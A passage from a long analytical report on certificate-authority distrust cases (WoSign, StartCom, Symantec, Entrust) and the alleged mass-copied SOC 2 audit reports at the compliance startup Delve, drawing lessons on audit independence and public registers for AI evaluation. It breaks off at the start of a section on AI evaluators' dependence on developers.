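Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company with its own browser, owned a majority of WoSign. Qihoo proposed to separate WoSign and StartCom and asked Mozilla to judge them individually. Being judged separately did not obviously help StartCom, which had a poor record of its own. In *StartCom & Qihoo Incidents*, Sleevi (2016) recalled that after the Heartbleed bug exposed servers' private keys in 2014, StartCom charged customers $25 to revoke a certificate. StartCom's founder, Eddy Nigg, replied that most of the incidents on Sleevi's list were minor and that the company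 had dealt with them properly.

### A cut-off that relied on WoSign's own dates

Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) announced the sanction on October 24. Firefox would reject certificates from either company with a start date after October 21, 2016, but continue to accept older ones. Mozilla also blocked the backdated certificates it had found.

The cut-off had an obvious weakness because it relied on the same date that WoSign had just admitted falsifying. Firefox could not yet check log timestamps, which browsers have used for later cut-offs. In *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom* (Wilson, 2016), the head of Mozilla's root program explained that there were too many certificates for Mozilla to list every approved domain, as it had done with the Chinese CA CNNIC in 2015. A participant counted about 196,000 valid certificates, of which 138,000 would still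 be valid a year later. Removing the roots immediately would have broken the websites using these certificates.

Mozilla threatened to remove all the affected roots immediately and permanently if anyone found another certificate backdated, by any means, to avoid the cut-off. Markham argued that WoSign could not backdate certificates on a large scale without being caught. Both companies had promised to log all new certificates and had published many of their old ones, so a supposedly old certificate that was missing from the logs would look suspicious. Relying on detection was reasonable with a company selling certificates to the public, but it offered less protection against a single false certificate used on a few victims.

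Sleevi objected that, as long as Firefox accepted WoSign's older certificates, makers of software that could not apply a cut-off date would be under pressure to keep trusting the roots completely.

WoSign had offered to issue certificates only for the Chinese market. Mozilla refused, saying that its users in China needed trustworthy CAs as much as anyone else. One participant accused Mozilla of taking sides in a trade war, citing a recent incident at Comodo, a Western CA that Mozilla had not punished. Markham replied that Comodo had investigated its mistake and explained it openly, while WoSign had broken the rules deliberately and lied about it. Mozilla did not publish a fixed scale of penalties, so CAs had to take this distinction partly on trust.

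### Apple, Google and the end of both CAs

Apple had announced its decision in September. WoSign had reached Apple's users through its relationships with StartCom and Comodo, according to SecurityWeek, so Apple blocked the intermediate certificate that WoSign used for free certificates. PKI Consortium (2016) gives Apple's cut-off as September 19.

Google chose the same date as Mozilla but was stricter about older certificates. From version 56, Chrome accepted them only if they met its logging policy or were issued for a limited set of known customers' domains. Whalley warned that some existing certificates would stop working, and that Google would gradually remove the exceptions until Chrome trusted neither company.

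Both CAs could apply to Mozilla again with new roots once they had fixed their systems, passed an outside security audit and logged every certificate. WoSign had to wait until June 2017, but StartCom could return sooner if it proved that WoSign no longer controlled its staff or code. WoSign rebuilt its software and commissioned the audit. In August 2017, however, Mozilla announced in *Removing Disabled WoSign and StartCom Certificates from Firefox 58* (2017) that it would completely remove the old roots, which took effect the following January. StartCom closed and stopped issuing certificates at the start of 2018. WoSign had already told customers in October 2016 that it would sell them certificates from another CA.

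Wang's departure was slower than the October report had implied. WoSign had said that he would lose his post, but he stayed on as acting chief executive. He was still writing for the company in January 2017. In *about WoSign vote*, Wang (2017) told the Forum that WoSign, StartCom and Qihoo 360 should have only one vote between them, which Qihoo 360 would cast as a browser maker.

### Why Mozilla rejected the auditor

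WoSign had passed its yearly audits by the Hong Kong office of the accounting firm Ernst & Young. Mozilla announced that it would no longer accept that office's audits.

The audit reports mentioned some faults, including 392 certificates with duplicate serial numbers, which WoSign had told the auditor about. They did not mention the flaws in the domain checks, and WoSign admitted that it should have disclosed the port problem to the auditor. This suggests that the audit depended heavily on what WoSign volunteered. Wang said such bugs were too technical for most auditors to find.

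Mozilla blamed WoSign for failing to disclose those flaws. Its case against Ernst & Young rested on faults the auditor should have found without help. In early 2015 WoSign had put an advertisement in the part of certificates that identifies the owner, where the rules allow only verified information. WoSign later found 15,211 affected certificates, and anyone who opened one could have seen the problem. WoSign was also running badly outdated software. An outsider discovered this from a screenshot in WoSign's incident report, which showed a network tool from December 2011. The audit covered a rule that CAs should install recommended security updates within six months.

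These failures don't show whether the auditor was careless or dishonest. Lamb argued that Mozilla did not need to know, since it could not rely on the office's reports in either case. Mozilla could judge the audits because it had WoSign's certificates to compare them with, but people who read an audit of an AI developer rarely have anything similar.

The ban was permanent and applied worldwide, but only to work by the Hong Kong office. A participant asked why Mozilla did not reject the whole firm, since headquarters had either approved the audits or failed to control its local branch. Markham answered that a global accounting brand is a group of local firms, and that Mozilla would consider a wider ban if similar problems appeared elsewhere. That limit was fair to the other offices, but it also meant that the global firm could lend its name to a local audit while facing few consequences when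 the audit failed.

The ban affected at least one other CA, CNNIC, which had used the same office and was trying to regain Mozilla's full trust. Markham proposed to let CNNIC's application continue while a different auditor did the next yearly audit. One participant wanted the new auditor to recheck a random part of the period that Ernst & Young had already covered, similar to the repeat visits to polluting plants in Gujarat. The recheck would have given Mozilla some evidence about the office's work for clients other than WoSign.

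Ernst & Young Hong Kong does not seem to have answered the criticism in public. A later entry on Mozilla's bug tracker, *Ernst & Young Hong Kong* by wthayer, records the disqualification and contains no reply from the firm. Mozilla does not require a reply, and its *CA/Auditor Compliance* notes that some audit firms strictly control what their employees may say in public forums.

In October 2026 the Hong Kong office was still the only auditor on Mozilla's list of refused auditors. This is only weak evidence that the others are better, because Mozilla acknowledges that nobody audits the auditors in a way that lets the public easily judge their work.

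## Symantec (2017) and Entrust (2024), large authorities removed in stages

The American security company Symantec was a far bigger problem for browser makers than WoSign and StartCom. It had bought several of the oldest certificate authorities (CAs), including Verisign and Thawte, and its CAs had issued more than 30% of all web certificates valid in January 2015. A browser that rejected them all at once would have shown warnings across much of the web.

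Entrust, another long-established CA, was smaller than Symantec, but its customers included some of the world's largest banks and airlines. Browser makers eventually stopped trusting both companies. By the time they removed Entrust, they had a way to do so without breaking existing certificates.

### Symantec's test certificates

In September 2015 Google found in the public logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec employees had created it as a test. Symantec then disclosed 23 such certificates, covering five organisations. According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015), Google's staff found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec searched again and reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains.

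The practice went back to 2009, according to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*. Testers had old tools that let them skip the usual review, and the staff who checked applications did not always check their colleagues' applications. Symantec fired three employees. It also said that no test certificate had left its network, which Mozilla found hard to reconcile with the fact that the google.com certificate had appeared in a public log.

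Google kept trusting Symantec but required it to log every certificate it issued from June 1, 2016, nearly two years before Chrome applied the same rule to all CAs. Logging was a small burden on Symantec, and it let outsiders check whether the company had improved.

### Partner firms and 30,000 certificates

Symantec had not improved enough. On January 19, 2017, Andrew Ayer of SSLMate posted an analysis of Certificate Transparency logs. According to Symantec, he had identified roughly 270 suspicious certificates from several CAs, including Symantec.

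The misissuance was traced to CrossCert, a Korean company that was one of four partner firms able to check applicants and issue certificates under Symantec's intermediate certificates. Nothing in a certificate showed whether a partner had issued it. Symantec's system flagged requests that seemed to break the rules, but CrossCert's staff could override the flags, and nobody at Symantec reviewed the overrides. Mozilla counted 127 confirmed cases of misissuance by CrossCert. Some of the certificates named domains that neither company controlled, and others contained typing errors or filler such as "test".

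CAs already knew that letting partners check domains was dangerous. In 2011 an attacker broke into several resellers of the CA Comodo and obtained certificates for Google, Yahoo and Skype. Comodo then stopped letting resellers check domains, but Symantec kept relying on partners, as SSLMate notes in its list of CA failures.

Symantec said it had supervised its partners through their yearly audits, and that CrossCert's auditor had let it down. But Mozilla found that Symantec had overlooked obvious problems in the audits themselves:

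- Certsuperior's audit described poorly trained staff issuing certificates on an insecure network. Before 2016 its auditor did not even have a licence for this type of audit.
- CrossCert had narrowed its audit to save money, leaving out some of the Symantec roots under which it could issue certificates. Symantec noticed only in 2017.
- Certisur had apparently never had an audit against the Baseline Requirements.

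Browser makers had missed warnings too. Symantec's audits for 2015 reported that unauthorised employees could issue certificates and that some outside companies with their own Symantec intermediates lacked proper audits. Mozilla received these reports without objecting, and later accepted that it could not fairly punish Symantec just because the reports existed. Symantec split its 2016 audit year in two, and Mozilla suspected it did so to avoid a year-long report full of faults.

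Symantec quickly closed the partner program after the CrossCert problem became public. It promised to recheck all of CrossCert's more than 10,000 certificates, and any of the other partners' 20,000 or more certificates whose original checks looked deficient. It relied on the partners' own records to identify those.

These two groups explain why Google said the problem had grown from 127 certificates to "at least 30,000", while Symantec rejected the larger figure and said the number was 127. CrossCert had demonstrably broken the rules in 127 cases, while the 30,000 were all the certificates whose checks nobody could vouch for. Google was wrong to describe all 30,000 as misissued, but a website visitor had no way to tell which were sound.

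### Google's first proposal

On March 23, 2017, Google proposed three sanctions. Over six releases, Chrome would reduce the maximum lifetime it accepted for existing Symantec certificates from 33 months to nine. New certificates could last nine months at most. Chrome would also stop showing the owner's name in the address bar for sites, including PayPal, that used Symantec's Extended Validation (EV) certificates, the expensive kind for which a CA verifies the company behind a website.

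Google gave several reasons for not removing Symantec at once. People who see too many warnings learn to ignore them. If only one browser rejects a certificate, users tend to blame the browser. Some older devices recognised only the oldest CAs, many of which Symantec had bought, so website owners who needed to reach those devices might struggle to find a substitute. Symantec certificates accounted for 42% of certificate checks in Firefox, although Google thought this figure overstated the likely disruption.

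The gradual plan still angered website owners. One had already lost his StartCom certificates and accused Google of hurting innocent customers to punish their supplier. Another couldn't tell from the list of Chrome versions when his site would stop working. A third asked whether Google would ever remove Symantec completely or had accepted that it was "too big to fail".

Symantec objected that revoking all its partners' certificates would be disproportionate. Mozilla invited it to propose a remedy, as it had invited WoSign, and by May Symantec, Google and Mozilla were negotiating a revised Google plan. Qualys' *Google and Mozilla are Deprecating Existing Symantec Certificates* (2017) describes the result as an exchange in which Symantec agreed to let another CA, DigiCert, run its certificate operations and Google accepted a slower timetable. By September Symantec had sold its CA to DigiCert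 outright, according to The SSL Store's *Official* (2017).

| Release | Planned date | Symantec certificates it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome 65 | March 2018 | Those issued from the old systems after December 1, 2017 |
| Chrome 66 | April 2018 | Those issued before June 1, 2016 |
| Firefox 60 | May 2018 | Those issued before June 1, 2016 |
| Chrome 70 and Firefox 63 | October 2018 | All others from the old systems |

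Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* explains that certificates issued before June 2016 lost trust first because they carried the most risk. Until then, Symantec did not have to log every certificate it issued. The Google Chrome team acknowledged that the April date was much later than its own first target of August 2017 and Mozilla's target of late 2017.

Google and Apple also depended on Symantec, since both ran their own intermediates under one of its roots. Google used one of these intermediates to issue certificates for its own websites. When Mozilla set out its timeline in October 2017, a participant in the discussion asked which intermediates Mozilla might exempt. Exempting companies that ran their intermediates independently of Symantec was reasonable, but two of the companies judging Symantec were also among the customers with the most to lose.

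Symantec was too large to drop quickly, but it still lost its place in the market. The plan allowed about 19 months between Google's first proposal and the last stage, and during that time people kept relying on certificates from a CA that Google no longer trusted.

### Entrust's promises and its late revocations

Entrust got into trouble over faults that had no known victims. In 2020 it issued certificates using a different hash function from the one Mozilla required, and at first it decided to let them expire instead of revoking them. After criticism it made seven promises, the first of which was never again to decide not to revoke. It also promised to plan for revocation within the required 24 hours or five days, and to recommend that customers automate replacing certificates.

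In March 2024 Ryan Dickson of Chrome's root program alerted Entrust to another fault. Entrust's EV certificates lacked a required link to the company's practice statement. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) puts the number affected at about 26,668. Entrust argued that the rules were ambiguous, that the missing link had no effect on security and that revoking the certificates would hurt customers. It proposed changing the rule and kept issuing faulty certificates for 12 days after publishing its first report on the problem.

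Entrust gave in on March 18, after the five-day deadline for revocation had passed. Its incident report on the delay, *Entrust* by paul.vanbrouwershaven (2024), lists the reasons customers gave for needing more time. Some said they could not replace so many certificates by hand, and others said they had banned changes to their systems around Easter or the end of the financial quarter. Entrust gave many of them more time, especially banks, payment networks, airlines and government agencies.

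By May 1, only 55% of the certificates had expired or been revoked. Later that month, 8,580 were left, spread over 34 of the 944 affected customer accounts. JPMorgan Chase, Delta Air Lines and Bank of America held more than two-thirds of these remaining certificates.

Entrust had a point, because taking a bank offline over a missing link would do more harm than the missing link could. In October 2024 even Mozilla told the CA/Browser Forum that the rules on revocation should focus on security, not ordinary administrative faults. But the way a CA and its customers handle a harmless fault also shows how they would cope with a dangerous one, and the owners of these websites could not have waited two months if a thief had stolen their keys.

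Entrust was also partly responsible for its customers' slowness. In 2019 it cited their lack of automation as a reason to vote against shorter certificate lifetimes. In 2020 it promised to recommend automation to them, but by 2024, according to participants on Mozilla's mailing list, it was charging extra for automation.

When someone on Bugzilla asked in the spring to discuss distrusting Entrust, Mozilla's representative answered that "no such action is being considered". By May, however, Mozilla had listed 15 recent incidents involving Entrust. Several were failures to handle other incidents on the list properly, such as late reports and unanswered complaints. In a letter to its mailing list, Mozilla (2024) called the original faults "relatively minor" but said that Entrust's response had made them much worse. It gave the company until June 7 to explain itself and propose measurable improvements.

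Entrust's report did not persuade its critics. One pointed to an item that read only "Establish cross-functional change control board: Complete", without saying what the board would decide or how anyone could tell if it worked. The same critic found that the report repeated several of the seven promises Entrust had made in 2020.

### The end of Entrust's certificate business

Google had read that report and a revised version before it announced its decision on June 27. Dickson (2024), in *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*, accused Entrust of wilful violations, incomplete incident reports and a habit of blaming others, and cited a six-year history of similar failures. Chrome would reject Entrust certificates first logged after October 31. Google later moved that date to November 11 to match a Chrome release.

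Mozilla followed on July 31. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, wrote that Entrust's new commitments did not differ meaningfully from those it had broken. Mozilla chose November 30 as its cut-off. A participant asked why it had not used Google's date, since a website owner who tested a new certificate in only one browser might wrongly conclude that it worked everywhere. Apple's cut-off was different again, November 15 according to DigiCert.

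In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Entrust's chief executive admitted that the company had given customers extensions that the rules did not allow, and that keeping its earlier promises could have helped prevent the incidents (Wilkinson, 2024).

Entrust tried to keep its customers through a deal with another CA, SSL.com. Entrust would vet applicants, while SSL.com would check domains, issue and revoke the certificates, and be responsible for any mistakes. Mozilla supported the arrangement, which left domain checks with the CA that owned the root and so avoided the main weakness of Symantec's partner program. But in January 2025, Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo. That September, Sectigo (2025) announced it had finished moving the customers and more than half a million certificates to its own system.

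### How the staged method works

Symantec's customers had to replace certificates that had not yet expired. Entrust's did not, because Chrome used a newer method, which Closure's *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025) explains:

1. The browser maker announces a cut-off date for the CA's roots.
2. The browser checks when a certificate under those roots first entered a public log, using its signed certificate timestamps (SCTs).
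3. If the earliest timestamp is on or before the cut-off date, the browser accepts the certificate until it expires. Otherwise it shows a warning.
4. When customers need to renew, they go to another CA.
5. Once the last of the old certificates has expired, the browser maker removes the roots.

A customer could get a new Entrust certificate just before the cut-off and use it for another year. That is acceptable if a CA has been lax but nobody has attacked it. After a break-in, the browser maker can instead set the cut-off just before the attacker got in. Certificates issued before then keep working, and the browser rejects the rest.

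The method works only because customers can easily find a substitute. Dozens of CAs sell much the same product, and any browser that trusts a CA's root will accept that CA's certificates. Finding a substitute was harder for Symantec customers who had to support old devices.

Removing an authority in stages also requires certificates to expire soon. In 2017 some certificates had been in use for years, so waiting for all of Symantec's to expire would have taken too long. By 2024 new certificates could last at most 398 days, and under the coming 47-day limit a browser maker will be able to finish the removal less than two months after the cut-off.

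Someone other than the CA must record when each certificate was issued, or the CA can backdate its certificates, as WoSign did. Chrome used the logs' timestamps for Entrust, but Firefox still relied on the start date that Entrust wrote into each certificate. Ayer (2024), in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, judged that this gave almost no protection, because Firefox did not yet require logging and a CA could keep a backdated certificate out of the logs. He suggested that Firefox instead reject any Entrust certificate that expired after January 2, 2026, 398 days after Mozilla's cut-off. Entrust could still have backdated a certificate, but Firefox would not have accepted one that lasted beyond the day when Mozilla could remove the roots anyway.

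Finally, something must enforce the decision automatically. Browsers do this for their users, but Ayer found that most other software would get the Entrust decision wrong, because the files that list its trusted roots have no place for a cut-off date. Most suppliers of these files ignored the date, so programs using them would still accept new Entrust certificates. A few left out Entrust's roots altogether, so programs using their files would also reject the old certificates that Mozilla wanted to keep working.

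AI evaluation meets few of these conditions. Developers can choose from only a handful of evaluators for the hardest tests, an evaluator's report has no expiry date, and no software stops anyone from relying on a bad report.

### Chunghwa Telecom, Netlock and routine use

In May 2025 Google announced that it would apply the same method to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, with a cut-off of July 31. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) repeats much of the wording it used about Entrust. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) describes "a weary nod of recognition" at the news, which it presents as one more case of a CA failing to learn from others.

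Browser makers now also set cut-off dates for CAs that nobody has lost confidence in. In July 2026 Chrome retired three DigiCert roots because it wants CAs to keep separate roots for websites. Certificates issued before the cut-off stay valid until they expire, according to DigiCert's *Google Chrome Root Removal*. Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA whose intermediates broke a new Chrome rule, wrote on Mozilla Bugzilla that it would accept a cut-off of September 30, 2026 instead of asking for an exemption.

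### Discretion and the advantage of size

No published rule specifies how many incidents, or what kind, will get a CA removed from a browser's list. Entrust missed revocation deadlines, but Let's Encrypt also missed one in March 2020, and no root program seems to have punished it for that. It had to revoke about 2.7 million certificates and left just over a million of them in place at the deadline because many websites were still using them.

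The two cases differ in ways that justify different treatment. Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Requirements for Timelines Certificate Problem Reports and Revocations* reports that Let's Encrypt revoked 1.7 million certificates by the deadline and disclosed the delay before the deadline passed. The episode led to a tool that tells a customer's software when to renew early. Four years later, Entrust was still promising to add that tool to its system. But these differences are matters of attitude and effort, and a CA cannot know in advance how a browser maker will judge them.

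A fixed scale of penalties would be more predictable, though a CA could also use it to work out how lax it could safely be. More kinds of penalty might help more. *Beyond Distrust, what can a root program do?* suggests that a root program could sharply reduce the maximum lifetime of a CA's certificates before considering distrust. Google's first plan for Symantec included a measure like this. Shorter lifetimes would push customers towards automation and make the CA easier to drop later.

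The complaint that small CAs fare worse than large ones has some support in the amount of warning that each received:

| CA | Decision or first proposal | Last date for acceptable new certificates | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoSign and StartCom | October 24, 2016 | October 21, 2016 (Firefox) | None |
| Symantec | March 23, 2017 | December 1, 2017 (Chrome) | 8 months |
| Entrust | June 27, 2024 | November 11, 2024 (Chrome) | 4½ months |
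| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | May 30, 2025 | July 31, 2025 (Chrome) | 2 months |

There are other explanations besides size. WoSign had lied and backdated certificates, so giving it months of warning would have been reckless. The two most recent decisions did not affect existing certificates, so customers needed less time to prepare. But small CAs also got less of an explanation. Dickson's notice about Entrust cited 36 examples of the company's failures. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025), the notice about Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, mentioned "patterns of concerning behavior" but cited no incidents. Anyone can look up a CA's record on Bugzilla, but they would have to guess which incidents had influenced the decision.

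Google's test, which weighs a CA's value against its risk, also favours large CAs by design, since a CA with few customers does badly even if it is no more careless than a large one. This is defensible because a browser maker's duty is to its users, and removing a large CA causes them more trouble. Still, the delay gave Symantec and Entrust time to find a buyer for their certificate businesses, while StartCom closed.

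Shorter lifetimes will reduce this advantage, since even the largest CA's certificates will expire within weeks. Moving its customers to other CAs will still be difficult. If browser makers ever had to drop Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates for free, other CAs would need to take on its huge volume almost immediately, and many small websites have never paid for a certificate.

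## Delve (2026), allegedly copied audit reports that no one could compare

Browser makers built their cases against WoSign and Symantec from certificates that anyone could download. Companies that buy software rely on outside audits of their suppliers' security, but each buyer sees only the reports that its own suppliers send. In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused Delve, a startup that prepares companies for these audits, of mass-producing the reports, including the parts that auditors are supposed to write. Delve denies the accusation.

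### SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on how well a company protects the data it handles. The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, sets the criteria, and only a licensed accounting firm may give the opinion. A Type I report covers the design of the company's security measures, called controls, on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often a few months.

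The company describes its systems, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor must design a test for each control, record the result and write the overall opinion. A buyer gains little from the report unless the auditor does this work independently.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Certification firms check companies against it and issue certificates to those that pass. National accreditors approve some of these firms, as they do for the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001, but unaccredited firms can sell certificates too. A careful buyer therefore has to look up who issued a certificate.

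Both are voluntary and neither covers how an AI model behaves, but large customers often refuse to buy without one. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, writes that purchasing teams demand a SOC 2 report and then tend to stop asking questions. Chio runs a company that assesses suppliers' risks, so he has a commercial interest in making this claim. AI startups feel the pressure too. Constantin (2026), in *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing*, describes a billboard campaign during New York's Tech Week. Scytale, another compliance company, used it to warn founders that a potential customer had just asked for a SOC 2 report they didn't have.

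SOC 2 reports can contain network diagrams and employees' signatures, so companies usually show them only to customers and serious prospects, under confidentiality terms.

### What the leak contained

Delve sold software and templates that were meant to get a company through an audit in days instead of months. It had raised $32 million, and its customers included the AI companies Lovable, Bland and Wispr Flow. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) writes as someone who worked for one customer and compared notes with people at several others.

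In December 2025 someone anonymously emailed hundreds of customers to say that a Delve spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was open to the public. DeepDelver says that Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that human error had exposed a document linking to draft reports. In April 2026, in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik instead blamed an attacker who had posed as a customer. Both times he acknowledged that the spreadsheet was Delve's.

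DeepDelver counted 575 files behind the links: 81 ISO 27001 forms and 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II. Chio and others repeated that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, but that figure is the number of reports that contained the same sentence about security software on employees' computers. DeepDelver found other shared sentences, some of them ungrammatical, in almost every report, and side-by-side comparisons suggested that much of the remaining text matched. But these sentences came from each company's description of itself, where customers might reasonably start from a template.

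The auditor's part is more damaging. In all 259 Type II reports, the auditor said it could not test the same four controls because nothing had happened to trigger them. Every company had supposedly gone through its audit period without a security incident, a significant change in key staff's roles, a cyber incident or the loss of a customer.

A short period without a security incident is ordinary for a small company. If each had a 99% chance of one, and the chances were independent, all 259 would manage it with a probability of:

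0.99^259 ≈ 7%

That would be unusual but not absurd. Losing no customers is harder to believe. Even if each company had a 95% chance of keeping every customer, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 600,000.

The wording also points to copying. The sentence about security incidents was missing the same word in all 259 reports ("because there no security incidents"). Under the control for cybersecurity insurance, every report gave a result about cyber incidents instead of stating whether the company had insurance. An auditor who had read that entry carefully even once would probably have corrected it.

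### Were the conclusions written before the audit?

Some of the leaked drafts already contained the auditor's tests, the results and a favourable opinion, but still had blanks where the customer was supposed to describe its business and sign. In one row of the spreadsheet, someone had typed "g" into nearly every field, and that row linked to an audit report on a company called "g".

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says that Delve only supplies a draft, which customers edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Delve also says that the templates come from auditors, and that similar text is normal because many companies adopt the same controls.

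This explanation is reasonable for a draft, since an auditor could start from a standard set of tests and a placeholder opinion, then change the results after looking at the evidence. But DeepDelver compared the drafts for two companies, Ziina and Cluely, with their final reports and found that the text was identical except for the auditor's digital signature. DeepDelver says the same was true of the other companies in the spreadsheet, but two published comparisons are weak evidence for a claim about hundreds of reports.

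DeepDelver also gives first-hand evidence. The standard Type II report recorded that the auditor had inspected proof of daily backups, as well as confidentiality agreements signed by a sample of new contractors. DeepDelver's company made no daily backups and had no contractors. It had also adopted minutes that Delve wrote for a board meeting that never took place. Delve says such minutes are templates for customers to correct. If DeepDelver's account is accurate, the customer gave false evidence and the auditor accepted it, regardless of who wrote the report.

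Not every audit followed the template. Prescient Assurance's report on Lovable contained tests and conclusions specific to Lovable, but its description of the company's security repeated Delve's standard text.

### Later disclosures and the audit firms

The second part of DeepDelver's *Delve* drew on a new whistleblower but dealt mainly with an accusation that Delve had copied another startup's software. Kaushik replied that Delve had built on open-source code whose licence allowed commercial use.

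The consultancy Development Corporate describes other leaked material that relates more directly to the audits: a recording about Delve's relationship with its auditors and screenshots of an internal channel called "Project Audit Automation". It argues that these contradict Delve's claim to have nothing to do with producing reports. The channel's name alone proves little, since automating evidence collection would be legitimate. But Kaushik announced in April that Delve was halting "any automation that interacts with audit workflows", so it evidently had some automation of that kind.

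DeepDelver alleges that over six months more than 99% of Delve's customers went through two audit firms, Accorp for SOC 2 and Gradient for ISO 27001, and that both operated from India with American mailing addresses. Delve had advertised its auditors as American, though an auditor's location shows nothing about the quality of the work. DeepDelver also reports that someone at Gradient offered both audits for less than $2,000 in total. As with the cheap pollution audits in Gujarat, it is hard to see how such a fee could pay for the testing.

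Development Corporate reports that Accorp publicly denied any affiliation with Delve. "Affiliation" could mean common ownership, in which case the denial does not address whether Accorp signed the reports or what it checked before signing. The other firms that DeepDelver accused do not seem to have replied publicly.

### What investors, customers and accountants did

Delve's investors and customers reacted within weeks. Infinity Compliance reports that by April 4 the startup accelerator Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory and the two had parted ways. Insight Partners, which had led Delve's largest funding round, deleted posts about the investment but later restored its main announcement, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Lovable, Wispr Flow and the AI company 11x announced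 moves to rival platforms.

Kaushik conceded that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. He said it was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards, but he did not name them. Delve offered customers a free new audit and a free penetration test, in which a security specialist tries to break into their systems. The offer is useful to customers with unintentional gaps in their records, but Delve would again be introducing them to the auditor.

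The AICPA responded through peer review, in which accountants inspect one another's firms. AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) requires a review of each enrolled firm every three years. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* says that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a reviewer sees warning signs, such as an implausibly fast audit, the guidance suggests taking several reports, often about five, from different partners in the firm and comparing them with one another and with those from earlier years. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work may not meet professional standards.

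The article does not name Delve, and the AICPA had published a warning about "fast and easy" SOC audits before the allegations came out. But the guidance weakens Delve's defence that overlap is normal, because the AICPA expects the auditor to adapt the testing to each company's risks, even if two companies have the same controls.

Five reports are enough if a firm copies everything. If it copies only a fraction f of its reports from one template, the chance that a random sample of five contains at least two copies is:

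1 − (1 − f)^5 − 5f(1 − f)^4

This probability is about 81% if half the reports are copies, but only 26% if a fifth are. The reviewer also sees only one firm's reports at a time. One leaked draft had the cover of a different firm, Accorian, but Accorp's licence number and the same text as Accorp's reports. If a platform spread one template across several firms, each firm could pass its review as long as none had enough copies to attract attention.

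The AICPA planned to contact reviewers of firms with SOC 2 clients early, starting June 1, and it uses specialists to recheck some reviewers' conclusions. Customers may not learn the outcome, because firms can choose to keep their results out of the public search, according to Secureframe's *AICPA Peer Review*. Secureframe competes with Delve, but this criticism of the accountants is fair.

The allegations were still unproven in May, as Chio noted, and no criminal charge or enforcement action against Delve seems to have become public by early December. It is unclear whether any accreditor, or any of the state boards that license American accounting firms, has acted against the firms in this case.

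### Who could have compared the reports

A buyer who received one Delve report would have seen a tidy document with a clean opinion and taken the missing word for a typing error. Only someone with many reports could see that every one was missing the same word and described the same uneventful few months.

Delve and its auditors could see many customers' reports together, but they had no commercial reason to raise the alarm. A large company that bought from several Delve customers might have had enough reports to notice the similarities, but only if its purchasing staff had read them side by side. DeepDelver writes that many buyers never opened the report.

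The audited companies knew the most about what was false, but they benefited from the clean reports. DeepDelver admits that when Delve's software gave a potential customer untrue answers about security, "we kept our mouths shut." A startup with an undeserved SOC 2 report has a reason to stay quiet until someone else exposes it, unlike a bank that finds a false certificate for its website.

Part of the pattern was public before the leak. Delve hosted "trust pages" where customers advertised their controls, and DeepDelver found that 321 of 322 such pages listed identical controls. Anyone could have compared the pages, but they did not include the auditors' tests, so the matching lists alone would have been consistent with Delve's explanation that companies adopt a standard list.

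### What a public register would have exposed

A rule could require every auditor to record each final SOC 2 report in a public register, with the auditor's name, the dates and a fingerprint of the text. The report itself would stay confidential.

The names and dates alone would have shown how much work each firm took on. If a firm with ten auditors signed 250 reports in six months, it would have had about one person-week for each. That could justify a closer look, but not a finding of fraud.

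The fingerprint needs some care. A single hash of the whole file, like the hashes in Certificate Transparency, would have missed the copying, because changing the company's name changes the hash completely. A register could measure similarity instead:

1. Remove names and other customer details from the auditor's section.
2. Take every run of eight consecutive words and hash it.
3. For two reports, count the distinct hashes that appear in both.
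4. Divide by the number that appear in either.

If two reports have 5,000 distinct hashes each and share 4,750, their similarity is 4,750 / 5,250, or about 90%. Anyone could then group the reports by similarity and find the same template under the names of several supposedly independent firms.

These fingerprints would leak some information. Audit reports use stock phrases, so a competitor could hash a likely sentence about a failed test and look for the hash in a company's entry. The register's operator could keep the hashes secret and publish only the similarity scores, but then the public would have to trust the operator.

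High scores would also catch honest firms that reuse standard wording. Telling them apart from a firm that copies results requires progressively more confidential material:

| Sign of trouble | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|
| One small firm signs hundreds of reports | Auditor names and dates |
| Reports from different firms share most of their text | Fingerprints |
| The result under a control answers a different question | The final reports |
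| The opinion existed before the customer supplied its details | Drafts with dates |
| The auditor never did the tests | The auditor's working papers, or someone at the audited company |

A register of final reports could not have settled whether Delve wrote the audit opinions in advance, because neither Delve nor the auditors would have entered the drafts. Fingerprints would also be easy to evade once people knew about them. A language model could have reworded each report so that no two shared a distinctive sentence, and the hundreds of reports in the register would have looked original.

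## FrontierMath, LMArena and METR, evaluators that depend on AI developers

The best-documented problems with AI evaluators so far involve Epoch AI, LMArena and METR. All three did the work they reported, whereas Delve's auditors allegedly did not. But each needed money, models to test or confidential data from the developers it evaluated, which gave the developers influence over what the public learned. METR disclosed the terms when it published, while the important details of Epoch AI's and LMArena's arrangements came out later.

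### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

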